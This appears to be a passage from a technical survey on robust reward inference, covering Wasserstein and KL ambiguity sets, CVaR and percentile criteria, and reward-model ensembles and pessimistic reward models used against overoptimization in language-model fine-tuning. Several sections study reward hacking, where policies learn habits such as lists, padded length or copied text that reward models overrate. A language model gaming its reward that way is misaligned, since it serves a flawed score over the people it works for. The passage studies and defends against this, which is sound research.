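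A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball contains every distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε. The lowest average return over this ball is the entropic value at risk at q = exp(−ε). Replacing the limit ε with a penalty proportional to KL(Q‖P) gives the soft minimum.

Neither set can give weight to a reward function that the agent never sampled. The CVaR limit divides each candidate's probability under P by q, and zero divided by q is still zero. The KL divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a candidate that P rules out. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, state formally that every member of a KL set must be absolutely continuous with respect to the set's centre. If the robot works from ten random draws that miss function 1, no value of q or ε makes it account for the −40.

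### Moving probability to new reward functions

A Wasserstein ball can include reward functions that are missing from the sample. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E‖r − r′‖,

where r follows P, r′ follows Q, and the minimum runs over all ways of pairing them. Each reward function is a list of scores, one for each state and action, and the norm ‖·‖ measures how far apart two lists are. Moving all the probability by 1 costs as much as moving 1% of it by 100, so a ball of radius θ = 1 allows either.

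Most work with these balls in reinforcement learning guards against errors in the transition probabilities, the use that the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An agent can also use them earlier, when it infers the rewards. In *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024) put a ball around noisy observations of a radar network and look for the utility functions with the lowest worst-case prediction error.

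Ruan and colleagues apply the ball to the rewards themselves. They prefer it to KL and related sets, which may contain distributions that are too extreme because they ignore how similar two reward functions are. They prove that the robust problem reduces to an ordinary one with a penalty:

maximize u · r̄ − θ‖u‖*,

where u is the vector of visit counts, r̄ is the mean reward function and ‖·‖* is the dual norm. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the dual norm is Euclidean length.

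If the adversary changes a reward function by Δ, the return changes by u · Δ, so it falls by at most ‖Δ‖ · ‖u‖*. The average size of the changes can't exceed θ, so the average loss can't exceed θ‖u‖*. The adversary achieves this loss by moving every candidate reward function a distance θ in the worst direction. The argument requires rewards that can take any value, because a limit on their range might block some of these moves.

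### The penalty in the garden

We can treat the garden as a single decision with three actions. A reward function is then a list of three returns, one for each route, and u lists the probabilities with which the robot takes them. The mean returns are 7.4, 6.9 and 5. With Euclidean distance, the robot maximizes

7.4u₁ + 6.9u₂ + 5u₃ − θ√(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²).

| Radius θ | Shortcut | Verge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
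| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 10 | 39% | 36% | 25% |
| 100 | 34% | 34% | 33% |

Any single route incurs the full penalty θ, so the robot can reduce the penalty only by mixing routes. It still crosses the plants at least a third of the time, however large the radius is.

The robot behaves this way because the formula depends on the posterior only through the mean. The shortcut's −40 under function 1 matters only through its effect on the shortcut's mean of 7.4, and the detour gets no extra credit for returning 5 under all ten functions. The penalty guards against an error of the same size in any of the three mean returns, and mixing is a sensible defence against that. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) gives a similar reduction for language models, in which a Wasserstein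 ball around a learned reward amounts to a norm ball around its scores.

The choice of norm can determine whether robustness affects the choice of policy at all. If distance is measured by the largest change in any single reward, the dual norm is the sum of the visit counts. That sum is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy that runs forever, so all these policies receive the same penalty and a robust agent chooses the same policy as one that maximizes the mean.

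A more useful choice is the Mahalanobis norm, which measures changes in units of the posterior's own spread, so a change of a given size counts for more when the reward is well known. The penalty becomes θ√(uᵀKu), or θ standard deviations of the return, where K is the covariance matrix of the rewards. If the garden robot must pick a single route, it now takes the shortcut for θ below about 0.04, the verge for θ between about 0.04 and 0.83, and the detour above that. The percentile criterion gives the same choices if returns are assumed to be normal, with θ in place of the multiplier z.

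### A robust percentile is a stricter percentile

Ruan and colleagues also apply the ball to the percentile criterion. The agent maximizes the return y that its policy reaches with probability at least 1 − q under every distribution in the ball. They prove that this is equivalent to the plain percentile criterion at a smaller tail fraction if the distribution at the centre is elliptical (the family that includes the normal), the distance uses the Mahalanobis norm and q is below 0.5. The other distributions in the ball need not be elliptical.

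To break a guarantee of y, the adversary has to raise the probability of a return below y to more than q. The cheapest way is to move the outcomes that lie just above y. By promising a lower y, the agent makes this more expensive, because fewer outcomes are below y to begin with and the adversary has to move the others further. If the centre is normal, the multiplier z for the new level is the smallest number, no lower than the original multiplier z₀, for which

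z[Φ(z) − (1 − q)] − φ(z₀) + φ(z) ≥ θ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The left side is the average distance the adversary has to move probability, in standard deviations.

Even a small radius lowers the tail fraction substantially. At q = 0.1, a radius of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.05, and a radius of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.003. This is because the adversary only has to move a few per cent of the probability near the threshold.

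Under these assumptions, any policy produced by guarding against errors in the distribution can also be produced by a smaller q. Ruan and colleagues therefore simplified their experiments by leaving out the radius and adjusting the tail fraction of the percentile criterion.

### The return-risk model and its test

The return-risk model of Ruan and colleagues maximizes a weighted average of the worst-case mean and the worst-case percentile. With λ as the weight on the mean, the agent solves

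maximize u · r̄ − λθ‖u‖₂ − (1 − λ) z √(uᵀKu),

where ‖u‖₂ is Euclidean length and z is the multiplier for the stricter percentile. This is a second-order cone program, like the percentile criterion for normal rewards. For 160 states and 160 actions, a commercial solver took 444 seconds. Their own algorithm took 168 and came within 0.4% of the best value, though the commercial solver was faster on small problems.

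Ruan and colleagues compared the return-risk model with its two components, with BROIL, and with a robust MDP that takes the worst case over a 99% confidence region for the rewards. One test used random problems with 10 states and 10 actions, and the other used a machine-replacement problem with 50 states and 2 actions. They gave each method between 100 and 500 samples of the rewards and ran 100 repetitions at each sample size. They scored the policies on mean return and on value at risk at q = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. They report that the return-risk model did best on every measure, with higher percentile returns than BROIL, and that the robust MDP was too conservative and did poorly in most cases.

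The comparison was set up to the advantage of the paper's own return-risk model. That model contains both of its components as special cases, so with good tuning it should rarely do worse than either. Cross-validation could choose among 25 settings for the return-risk model and 15 for BROIL, while the robust MDP had one fixed setting. That setting was extreme, because with 100 uncertain rewards a 99% confidence region extends about 11.7 standard deviations in every direction, compared with the 1.64 that the percentile criterion subtracts at q = 0.05.

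BROIL optimizes CVaR, which was not among the measures. The true rewards were also normally distributed, so no policy could have a disastrous outcome that its percentile failed to reflect. The formula for BROIL in the paper's appendix omits the cut-off that keeps each shortfall from going below zero. As printed, the program has no finite solution, so this is presumably an error in the text, not the code. The experiment supports the return-risk model for roughly normal rewards and an owner who cares about percentiles, but it doesn't test the model on a posterior like the garden's.

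### Ambiguity sets that use more of the posterior

The designer often knows why the posterior might be wrong, but a ball around one distribution doesn't represent that reason. For example, the demonstrator's reliability β may be uncertain, with each value of β leading to a different posterior P_β over reward functions. Bayesian ambiguity sets were developed for uncertain quantities such as customer demand, but they also fit this structure.

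Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draw a separate KL ball around each model, find the worst case in each and average the results. When the radius is small, this is approximately a weighted sum of the mean and the standard deviation under the posterior. Dellaporta and colleagues object that an average of worst cases is not itself a worst case, since no single distribution produces it. They propose two sets that each have a single worst distribution:

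posterior predictive: KL(Q ‖ average of P_β) ≤ ε,

posterior expectation: average of KL(Q ‖ P_β) ≤ ε.

Where the average is taken makes a large difference in the garden example. Suppose the robot has seen the owner take the detour once and gives equal weight to β = 0.1 and β = 1.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Functions 3 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with β = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
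| Posterior with β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.0006 |
| Centre of the posterior predictive set | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Centre of the posterior expectation set | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

For a finite list of candidates, the centre of the posterior expectation set is the geometric mean of the two posteriors, rescaled to add up to 1. A candidate that either posterior nearly rules out therefore gets little weight. The set is also empty until ε reaches 0.47, because no distribution is close to both posteriors. Here the candidates that favour the shortcut lose weight, but an overconfident β could just as easily take weight from the candidate under which a policy is a disaster. The posterior predictive set is safer against this kind of error.

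Dellaporta and colleagues developed the posterior expectation set because the posterior predictive set can fail when quantities are unbounded. If the data are normal with unknown mean and variance, the usual posterior predictive distribution is a Student t. Its tails are heavy enough that a KL ball of any positive radius around it contains distributions with arbitrarily bad averages. A finite sample from the Student t gives a finite answer, but only because the sample cuts off the tail. The problem does not arise when rewards are bounded.

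They tested the posterior expectation set on a shop deciding how much stock to order after seeing 20 days of demand. Over 200 simulated data sets, it gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of cost than the method of Shapiro and colleagues when each could draw 25 or 100 samples from its model. With 900 samples, the two performed about equally well. The older method needs more samples because it has to draw models first and then outcomes from each, so 25 samples amount to five models with five outcomes each.

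An ambiguity set can protect the agent without being a confidence region. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) built sets for unknown transition probabilities, using the states' estimated values to choose each set's size and location. In a simulation of controlling an invasive species, this made the guaranteed returns almost twice as tight as with Bayesian confidence regions. The guarantees were still too cautious, since they were allowed to fail 5% of the time and almost never did. Russel and Petrik attribute this partly to an adversary that can choose the worst transitions separately for each state and action. Chen and colleagues let the adversary choose both rewards and transitions separately in each state to keep planning tractable, but this adds the same extra pessimism as the stepwise minimum in Lavaland.

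### What the radius and the distance leave open

The tail fraction q is a probability, so a designer can interpret it without knowing the units of reward. The Wasserstein radius is harder to interpret because, with Euclidean distance, its meaning depends on the scale of the rewards and on how finely the designer divides the environment. If each cell of a map becomes four identical smaller cells that share its visits equally, the length of u and the penalty at the same θ both halve, even though the robot's behaviour and the owner's preferences haven't changed. Dellaporta and colleagues derive the smallest ε for which their set contains the true distribution, but this value depends on the true distribution, so in practice they have to estimate it from data, and an agent that never observes the true reward has even less information for such an estimate.

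An ambiguity set with too large a radius can give worse results than no ambiguity set. Wang and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward and scored them with a separate reward model that stood in for people's real preferences. Plain DRO reached a peak score of 0.79, below the 1.20 and 1.27 of PPO and GRPO, two standard training methods with no ambiguity set. A version that minimized the worst-case regret over the same kind of set reached 1.43. Wang and colleagues were testing their own method on a single benchmark, but the poor score of plain DRO fits the garden example, where caution led only to more mixing. Their method also approaches a uniform choice among all responses as the radius grows.

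The choice of distance also determines which errors the agent guards against. Under KL divergence, a modest misjudgement of probabilities is a small error and a missing candidate reward function is an infinite one. A Wasserstein ball can include the missing candidate, depending on what the distance compares. If it compares feature weights, every reward function in the ball is still a weighted sum of the same features, so a robot with no feature for wheel marks can't guard against an owner who hates them. If it compares the scores of individual states and actions, the ball includes that owner's reward function, but it also includes those of owners who object to arbitrary patches of bare paving, and under Euclidean distance these are no less plausible.

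## Combining several reward models when training language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model on human preferences also optimize a reward function that they have inferred from limited evidence. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, then adjusts the language model to increase

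r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from and β is the KL coefficient. The second term penalizes responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start. Any reward model overrates some responses, and training makes those responses more common because they score well. It also moves the language model toward kinds of text that the comparisons didn't cover, where the scores are less reliable. The learned score keeps rising, while the quality that people would perceive rises at first and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

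### Three rules for one response

One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing so for a response with scores r₁ to r_k:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum of the scores;
- the mean minus w times the variance of the scores, where w is a weight that the developer chooses.

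Hahami and colleagues later derived the mean, the minimum and the variance rule as limits or approximations of the soft minimum. If the three garden routes were the responses and the ten reward functions were the ensemble, the mean would select the shortcut and the minimum would select the detour. The variance rule would select the verge at w = 0.1 and the detour at w = 0.5.

Each rule gives a response one combined score, so developers can use it wherever they would use a single reward model. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest combined score, which requires no further training. In reinforcement learning, the combined score replaces r(x, y).

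The minimum and the variance rule also require the reward models to share a zero point, because training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant added to each model's scores for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

Taking the minimum for each response separately also lets a different reward model give the lowest score each time. Suppose five reward models are correct apart from independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the five scores for a response is then 1.16 below its true quality on average. If the developer instead averaged each reward model's scores over 1,000 prompts and took the lowest of the five averages, the result would be only about 0.04 too low, because most of the errors cancel. Taking the minimum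 for each response therefore discourages any response on which the reward models happen to disagree, while taking the minimum of the averages matters only when one reward model gives the policy's responses consistently low scores.

### A test with a known standard of quality

Asking people to judge every response during training would cost too much, so Coste and colleagues used a design introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and later scored the policies optimized against them. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the smaller reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The five reward models in each ensemble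 were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of that data and the random starting values of their output layer.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models beat the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Selecting responses by the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but selecting by the minimum or the variance rule never did.

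In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy's final performance was much lower.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the members' scores for the policy's responses. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with w = 0.1. This supports the usual explanation that a policy trained on the mean drifts toward responses that some members score too highly. An ensemble of four did noticeably better than one of three, but adding a fifth member helped little.

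These results show that caution helps against errors that differ between reward models. They are weaker evidence about errors in the preferences themselves, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. If human annotators tend to prefer longer answers regardless of content, every reward model trained on their comparisons can learn to reward length. Coste and colleagues also chose the best variance weight for best-of-n selection and the best KL coefficient for each method by looking at the final results, which a developer without a gold model can't do. However, they found that a range of variance weights worked about equally well.

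### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on three tasks. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of an assistant's replies. The third rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article. The reward models in each ensemble started either from one pretrained network or from five different ones. The table gives win rates for best-of-n selection, with 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies per prompt. A win means a larger reward model scores the selected response above one from the initial model.

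| Reward model or ensemble | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest reward models | Assistant, largest reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretrained network, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretrained networks, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretrained networks, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
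| Different pretrained networks, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The source of the ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining them, and the cautious rules beat the mean only with the smallest reward models. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging out errors rather than from aversion to uncertainty. These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because the experiments optimized against the reward models to different degrees. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves the output at most about 3.2 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence) from the initial model, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500, and a larger search finds more responses that a few members overrate.

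Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-n selection, but the more cautious rule, the mean minus the standard deviation, did not reliably do better there either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained the assistant against the smallest reward models and lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025, the evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five models with different pretraining, and from 1.70 to 0.64 with the mean minus the standard deviation. A second evaluator, a prompted language model that had not been trained on the same comparisons, revealed more reward hacking than the first.

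Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific changes in the policies' outputs. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training against the ensemble mean, the assistant wrote about half of its replies as lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, while news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble changed in the same ways, though lists became more common with only three of the five members.

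Neither cautious rule can detect a habit that all members of the ensemble reward. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. During training, a policy can move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The garden robot would have a similar problem if none of its ten reward functions gave any weight to the plants.

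### Mixing the minimum with the most confident score

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, combined the minimum with a less cautious score. Their reward model is one 8-billion-parameter network with five output heads, each of which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the "nominal" reward. The objective is λ times the nominal reward plus (1 − λ) times the minimum. It resembles the blend of mean and CVaR that Brown, Niekum and Petrik used, but with the nominal reward in place of the mean.

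Yan and colleagues define the objective with a minimum over the whole policy, which selects the single head with the lowest average reward across all prompts. Their experiments, however, appear to take the minimum separately for each response.

They trained a language model for 800 PPO steps at six values of λ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Compared with the nominal reward alone, average accuracy was 2.4% higher at λ = 0.4 and 2.0% higher at λ = 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 1.0% and 1.4%. Training on the minimum of the heads also gave better results than training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the mean gave results between the two and tended to make the model worse late in training.

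Yan and colleagues suggest that the minimum helps partly because it narrows the range of rewards, so a bad reward model does less damage. To test this, they replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. The language model deteriorated most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of the random rewards and least with a constant reward. But narrowing can't be the whole explanation. The minimum of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of 0.67, while their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. If only a narrow range mattered, the mean should have protected the model better than the minimum, but it didn't in their comparison with real scores.

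The benchmarks also measure reward hacking only indirectly. They test whether the model can still answer questions correctly, and a model could keep that ability while learning to pad its replies.

Ensembles commonly save compute by sharing one network between several heads. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes a version in which each member has only its own linear output layer, and another in which each also has a small set of adjustments to the shared network (LoRA). *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained a policy against three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network and found less overoptimization, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, than with a single reward model. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking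 better than linear heads. We would expect this from the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, because members that share more of their network are likely to share more of their errors.

### Pessimism inside the reward model

More recent work tries to make the reward model itself cautious, which removes the need to run several at once. This is partly because the KL penalty is a crude safeguard. It measures how far the policy has moved from the initial model, regardless of whether the reward model is accurate on the policy's new outputs.

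The KL penalty can therefore be too weak in some cases and too strong in others. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that it can be too weak for methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. When the comparisons cover some responses poorly, staying close to the initial model is not pessimistic enough to prevent reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives evidence that the penalty can also be too strong. Its method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic before PPO begins. When PPO ran without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, but the pessimistic one led to good policies at a large KL divergence from the initial model. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent hacking would have ruled out those policies. Hahami and colleagues also list work by Gupta and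 colleagues (2025), who build pessimism into a preference-based objective for the policy.

For best-of-n selection, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes penalizing unfamiliar responses with a method inspired by random network distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data and tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. Such errors could flag a strange response even if every member of an ensemble scored it highly. The paper proves that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n selection, but only for linear and two-layer networks under idealized training, a setting it describes as a simplified abstraction. The penalty may also miss some of the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Lists made up 8% of their preference data, so a single list-form reply might not look unfamiliar.

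A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference in reward between two responses then has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The predicted probability that people prefer the first response is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over that distribution.

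Training on this probability lowers σ where the model predicts preferences correctly and raises it where the model is wrong. For example, if the mean difference is 2, the predicted probability that people prefer the first response is 0.88 with no uncertainty and 0.78 with a standard deviation of 2. A small σ therefore fits the comparison better if people preferred the first response. If they preferred the second, a large σ fits better because it raises the predicted probability of that choice from 0.12 to 0.22.

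In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores has the same spread for every pair of responses, so the spread can't help to identify doubtful ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this model as the special case in which the difference follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1.

However, a learned σ is not necessarily epistemic uncertainty, because it also grows where annotators disagree, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reduce that disagreement. A single comparison also can't separate μ from σ, because a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 predicts the same probability as a difference of 1.24 with no uncertainty. The network has to distinguish them using patterns across many pairs, and far from the training data it extrapolates both.

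Hahami and colleagues add that the usual training labels omit annotators' confidence, so 51% and 99% preferences both become "preferred". They recommend keeping this confidence and training with a rule such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of a predicted probability.

### A variance penalty tied to the KL coefficient

Under the variance rule, the developer must choose the weight w. Hahami and colleagues set the soft minimum's temperature equal to the KL coefficient β, which gives w = 1/(2β) when rewards are normally distributed. Unlike a fixed w, this weight adjusts correctly if the developer rescales the rewards and β by the same factor.

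Hahami and colleagues support the rule with a derivation and an illustrative ensemble of ten, but not with a language-model training run. For a rough comparison, earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues include a PPO run with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a variance weight of 0.1. At that coefficient, the rule would have given a weight of 50. Under the rule, a weight of 0.1 would correspond to a KL coefficient of 5, which is 25 times the coefficient at which their single reward model already lost much of its performance.

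This gap doesn't refute the rule, since a good result at 0.1 doesn't show how a weight of 50 would have done. But the variance rule's success in that experiment isn't evidence for the proposed weight. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may have compensated for poorly calibrated variances, and that calibration becomes essential once the KL coefficient fixes the weight.

One could test this directly by training policies at several KL coefficients, trying a range of variance weights at each, and checking whether the best weight halves when the coefficient doubles. The test would also have to include errors that all the reward models share, because no variance weight can correct them.

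### Risk over responses

Some methods apply CVaR to the randomness in a language model's replies rather than to uncertainty about the reward function. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give a good reply to a prompt on one occasion and a harmful reply on another. These methods improve the replies that score lowest under a single reward model, which they treat as correct.

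An example has two assistants and ten equally credible reward models. Assistant A always gives the same reply, which nine of the models score at 8 and the tenth at −10. Assistant B gives one reply 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and all ten models score the first at 8 and the second at −10. To compute the CVaR over responses, we score each reply by its mean score across the ten models.

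| | Mean | CVaR over responses, worst 10% | CVaR over reward models, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 6.2 | 6.2 | −10 |
| Assistant B | 6.2 | −10 | 6.2 |

The two kinds of caution rank the assistants in opposite orders. Assistant B's bad replies are like the robot's skids on wet paving, and a developer can find such replies by sampling more. But sampling more replies from Assistant A won't help the developer find out whether the tenth reward model is right.

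The risk-averse RLHF of Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) belongs to the type that looks at responses. As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe it, the method samples replies, ranks them by reward and updates the policy using the lowest-scoring ones. In their notation, the objective is

E over prompts x of CVaR_α[r(x, Y) − β log(π(Y | x)/π₀(Y | x))],

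where Y is a random reply and α is the tail fraction. Liu and colleagues optimize the same quantity with a second network that predicts the threshold of the tail for each prompt, and they train one policy that can operate at many values of α. Both methods guard against rare toxic replies, provided that the reward model recognizes them as bad. If it gives a harmful reply a high score, that reply stays out of the tail and the method does nothing to discourage it.

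Tail objectives can also have a purpose unrelated to safety. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on problems such as mathematics questions, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, so the reward is certain. It groups several questions into a bundle and puts extra weight on bundles with low scores. This gives the model more signal on hard questions, where the usual method provides none if every sampled answer is wrong.

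An agent can be uncertain about both its outcomes and its reward function, and caution about one can make errors in the other more harmful. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an agent that maximizes CVaR over its trajectories while learning the reward from comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped. CVaR can multiply the weight of a trajectory in the tail by up to 1/α, so at α = 0.1 a reward error there can count ten times as much as it would in the mean. Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons about which the current reward estimate is very uncertain, because flipped labels do the most harm there.

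Their agent keeps a confidence set for the reward function separate from its CVaR calculation, and it plans with the most favourable reward function in the set. It is therefore cautious about random outcomes but optimistic about which reward function is correct. This suits an agent that receives a new comparison after every episode, but a language model trained against a fixed set of reward models gets no such feedback.

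## Whether to depart from expected value at all

Every rule between the mean and the worst case accepts a lower average return to protect against reward functions under which the policy would do badly. Under standard decision theory, an agent that trusts its posterior has no reason to do this. Those who reply to this objection reject different premises, so their arguments support different kinds of caution.

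### The argument for the mean

The objection rests on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. A forum post, *On The Independence Axiom*, lists its four axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness means the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it. Under independence, an agent that prefers gamble F to gamble G must also prefer a 30% chance of F to a 30% chance of G when the other 70% leads to the same third gamble in both cases. An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and maximized expected utility.

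For the garden robot, an outcome includes which reward function is true, so "plants trampled, and the owner minds terribly" is a single outcome. If the returns in the garden table are the utilities of such outcomes on a common scale, and the posterior is right, the robot should take the shortcut because it has the highest mean return.

The owner's dread of a disaster doesn't count against this, because the −40 already includes it. Compared with the detour, the shortcut gains 9 if function 3 is true and loses 45 if function 1 is true. If these were the only two possibilities, an owner with these utilities would accept the shortcut whenever the probability of disaster was below 9/54, or one in six. An owner who accepted it only below one in ten would have a utility of −76 for the disaster. The designer should then change the −40 to −76, but not also have the robot maximize CVaR, which would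 count her dread twice.

### How CVaR breaks independence

Suppose three candidate reward functions are equally likely, and policies A and B have the same return under candidate 3. At q = 2/3, CVaR is the average of a policy's two lowest returns.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Mean | CVaR, q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Policy B | 4 | 4 | 20 | 9.3 | 4 |
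| Policy A, lower shared return | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Policy B, lower shared return | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 2 |

Independence requires the agent to ignore the return that the two policies share. Ranking by the mean meets this requirement and puts A first whether the shared return is 20 or 0. Ranking by CVaR puts A first when it is 20 but B first when it is 0, because the shared return affects which other returns fall in the tail.

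The formula for CVaR with the threshold σ explains the reversal. For a fixed σ, the formula is an expected utility whose utility function rises steeply below σ and is flat above it. CVaR violates independence because σ depends on the policy. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) gives a related interpretation of maximizing the mean subject to a limit on CVaR. In this interpretation, the decision maker acts as if pessimistic about which of several utility functions to use, and the limit on CVaR introduces a loss-aversion factor.

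The soft minimum satisfies independence, because a return shared by two policies adds the same term to both sums of exponentials and so leaves their ranking unchanged. If returns measure minutes or money, an agent that uses the soft minimum may simply be maximizing expected utility, with a utility that is exponential in the return. The objection to departing from expected value applies to the soft minimum only if the returns are already utilities.

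CVaR also violates a weaker condition, that if two distributions have the same score, every probability mixture of them has that score too. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, by Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, studies measures that satisfy this condition, which are said to have convex level sets. At q = 0.5, a sure return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. If an unseen coin toss determines which of the two the agent gets, the CVaR is −2.5. The earlier coin tosses between policies had a different effect because the agent averaged the two returns under each candidate before looking at the tail.

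A risk measure is elicitable if, for some loss function, a forecaster can minimize expected loss only by reporting the measure's true value. This requires the measure to have convex level sets. Earlier work showed that CVaR is not elicitable. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) extends that result to all weighted averages of CVaRs except the mean, and concludes that it is unclear how to verify or compare forecasts of these measures.

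### Doubts about the posterior and the scale

One reply is that the posterior is probably wrong. A defender of the mean can answer that the agent should include its doubts in the posterior. For example, after seeing the owner take the detour once, the robot can weight the posteriors for β = 0.1 and β = 1 equally. The mean returns are then about −11 for the shortcut, 4 for the verge and 5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour without a special rule for risk.

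This answer works for errors that the designer can describe, but CVaR can serve as a rough allowance for errors of unknown origin. If an agent using CVaR can randomize, its choice in any one decision is also optimal for some expected-value maximizer with a more pessimistic posterior. The two kinds of agent differ over several decisions, because the posterior that would justify the CVaR choice can change each time the options change.

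Another reply is that the common scale is a convention. The mean depends on that scale, and averaging over possible scales doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which functions are held fixed. Suppose the designer thinks that function 1's returns should be either doubled or halved relative to the others, with equal probability, and keeps the return for waiting at the gate at zero. If the other nine functions stay fixed, the average multiplier for function 1 is 1.25, and the verge has the highest mean, at 6.9 against 6.4 for the shortcut. The same uncertainty can be expressed by fixing function 1 and rescaling the other nine. Their average multiplier is then 1.25, and the shortcut has the highest mean, at 10.25 against 8.6 for the verge.

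Without a common scale, the agent may be unable to compare some policies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality doesn't require complete preferences, although most decision theorists require that the agent could complete them consistently. Allowing incomplete preferences weakens the argument for the mean but doesn't support CVaR, which also needs a common scale.

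### Overestimates of the best-looking policy

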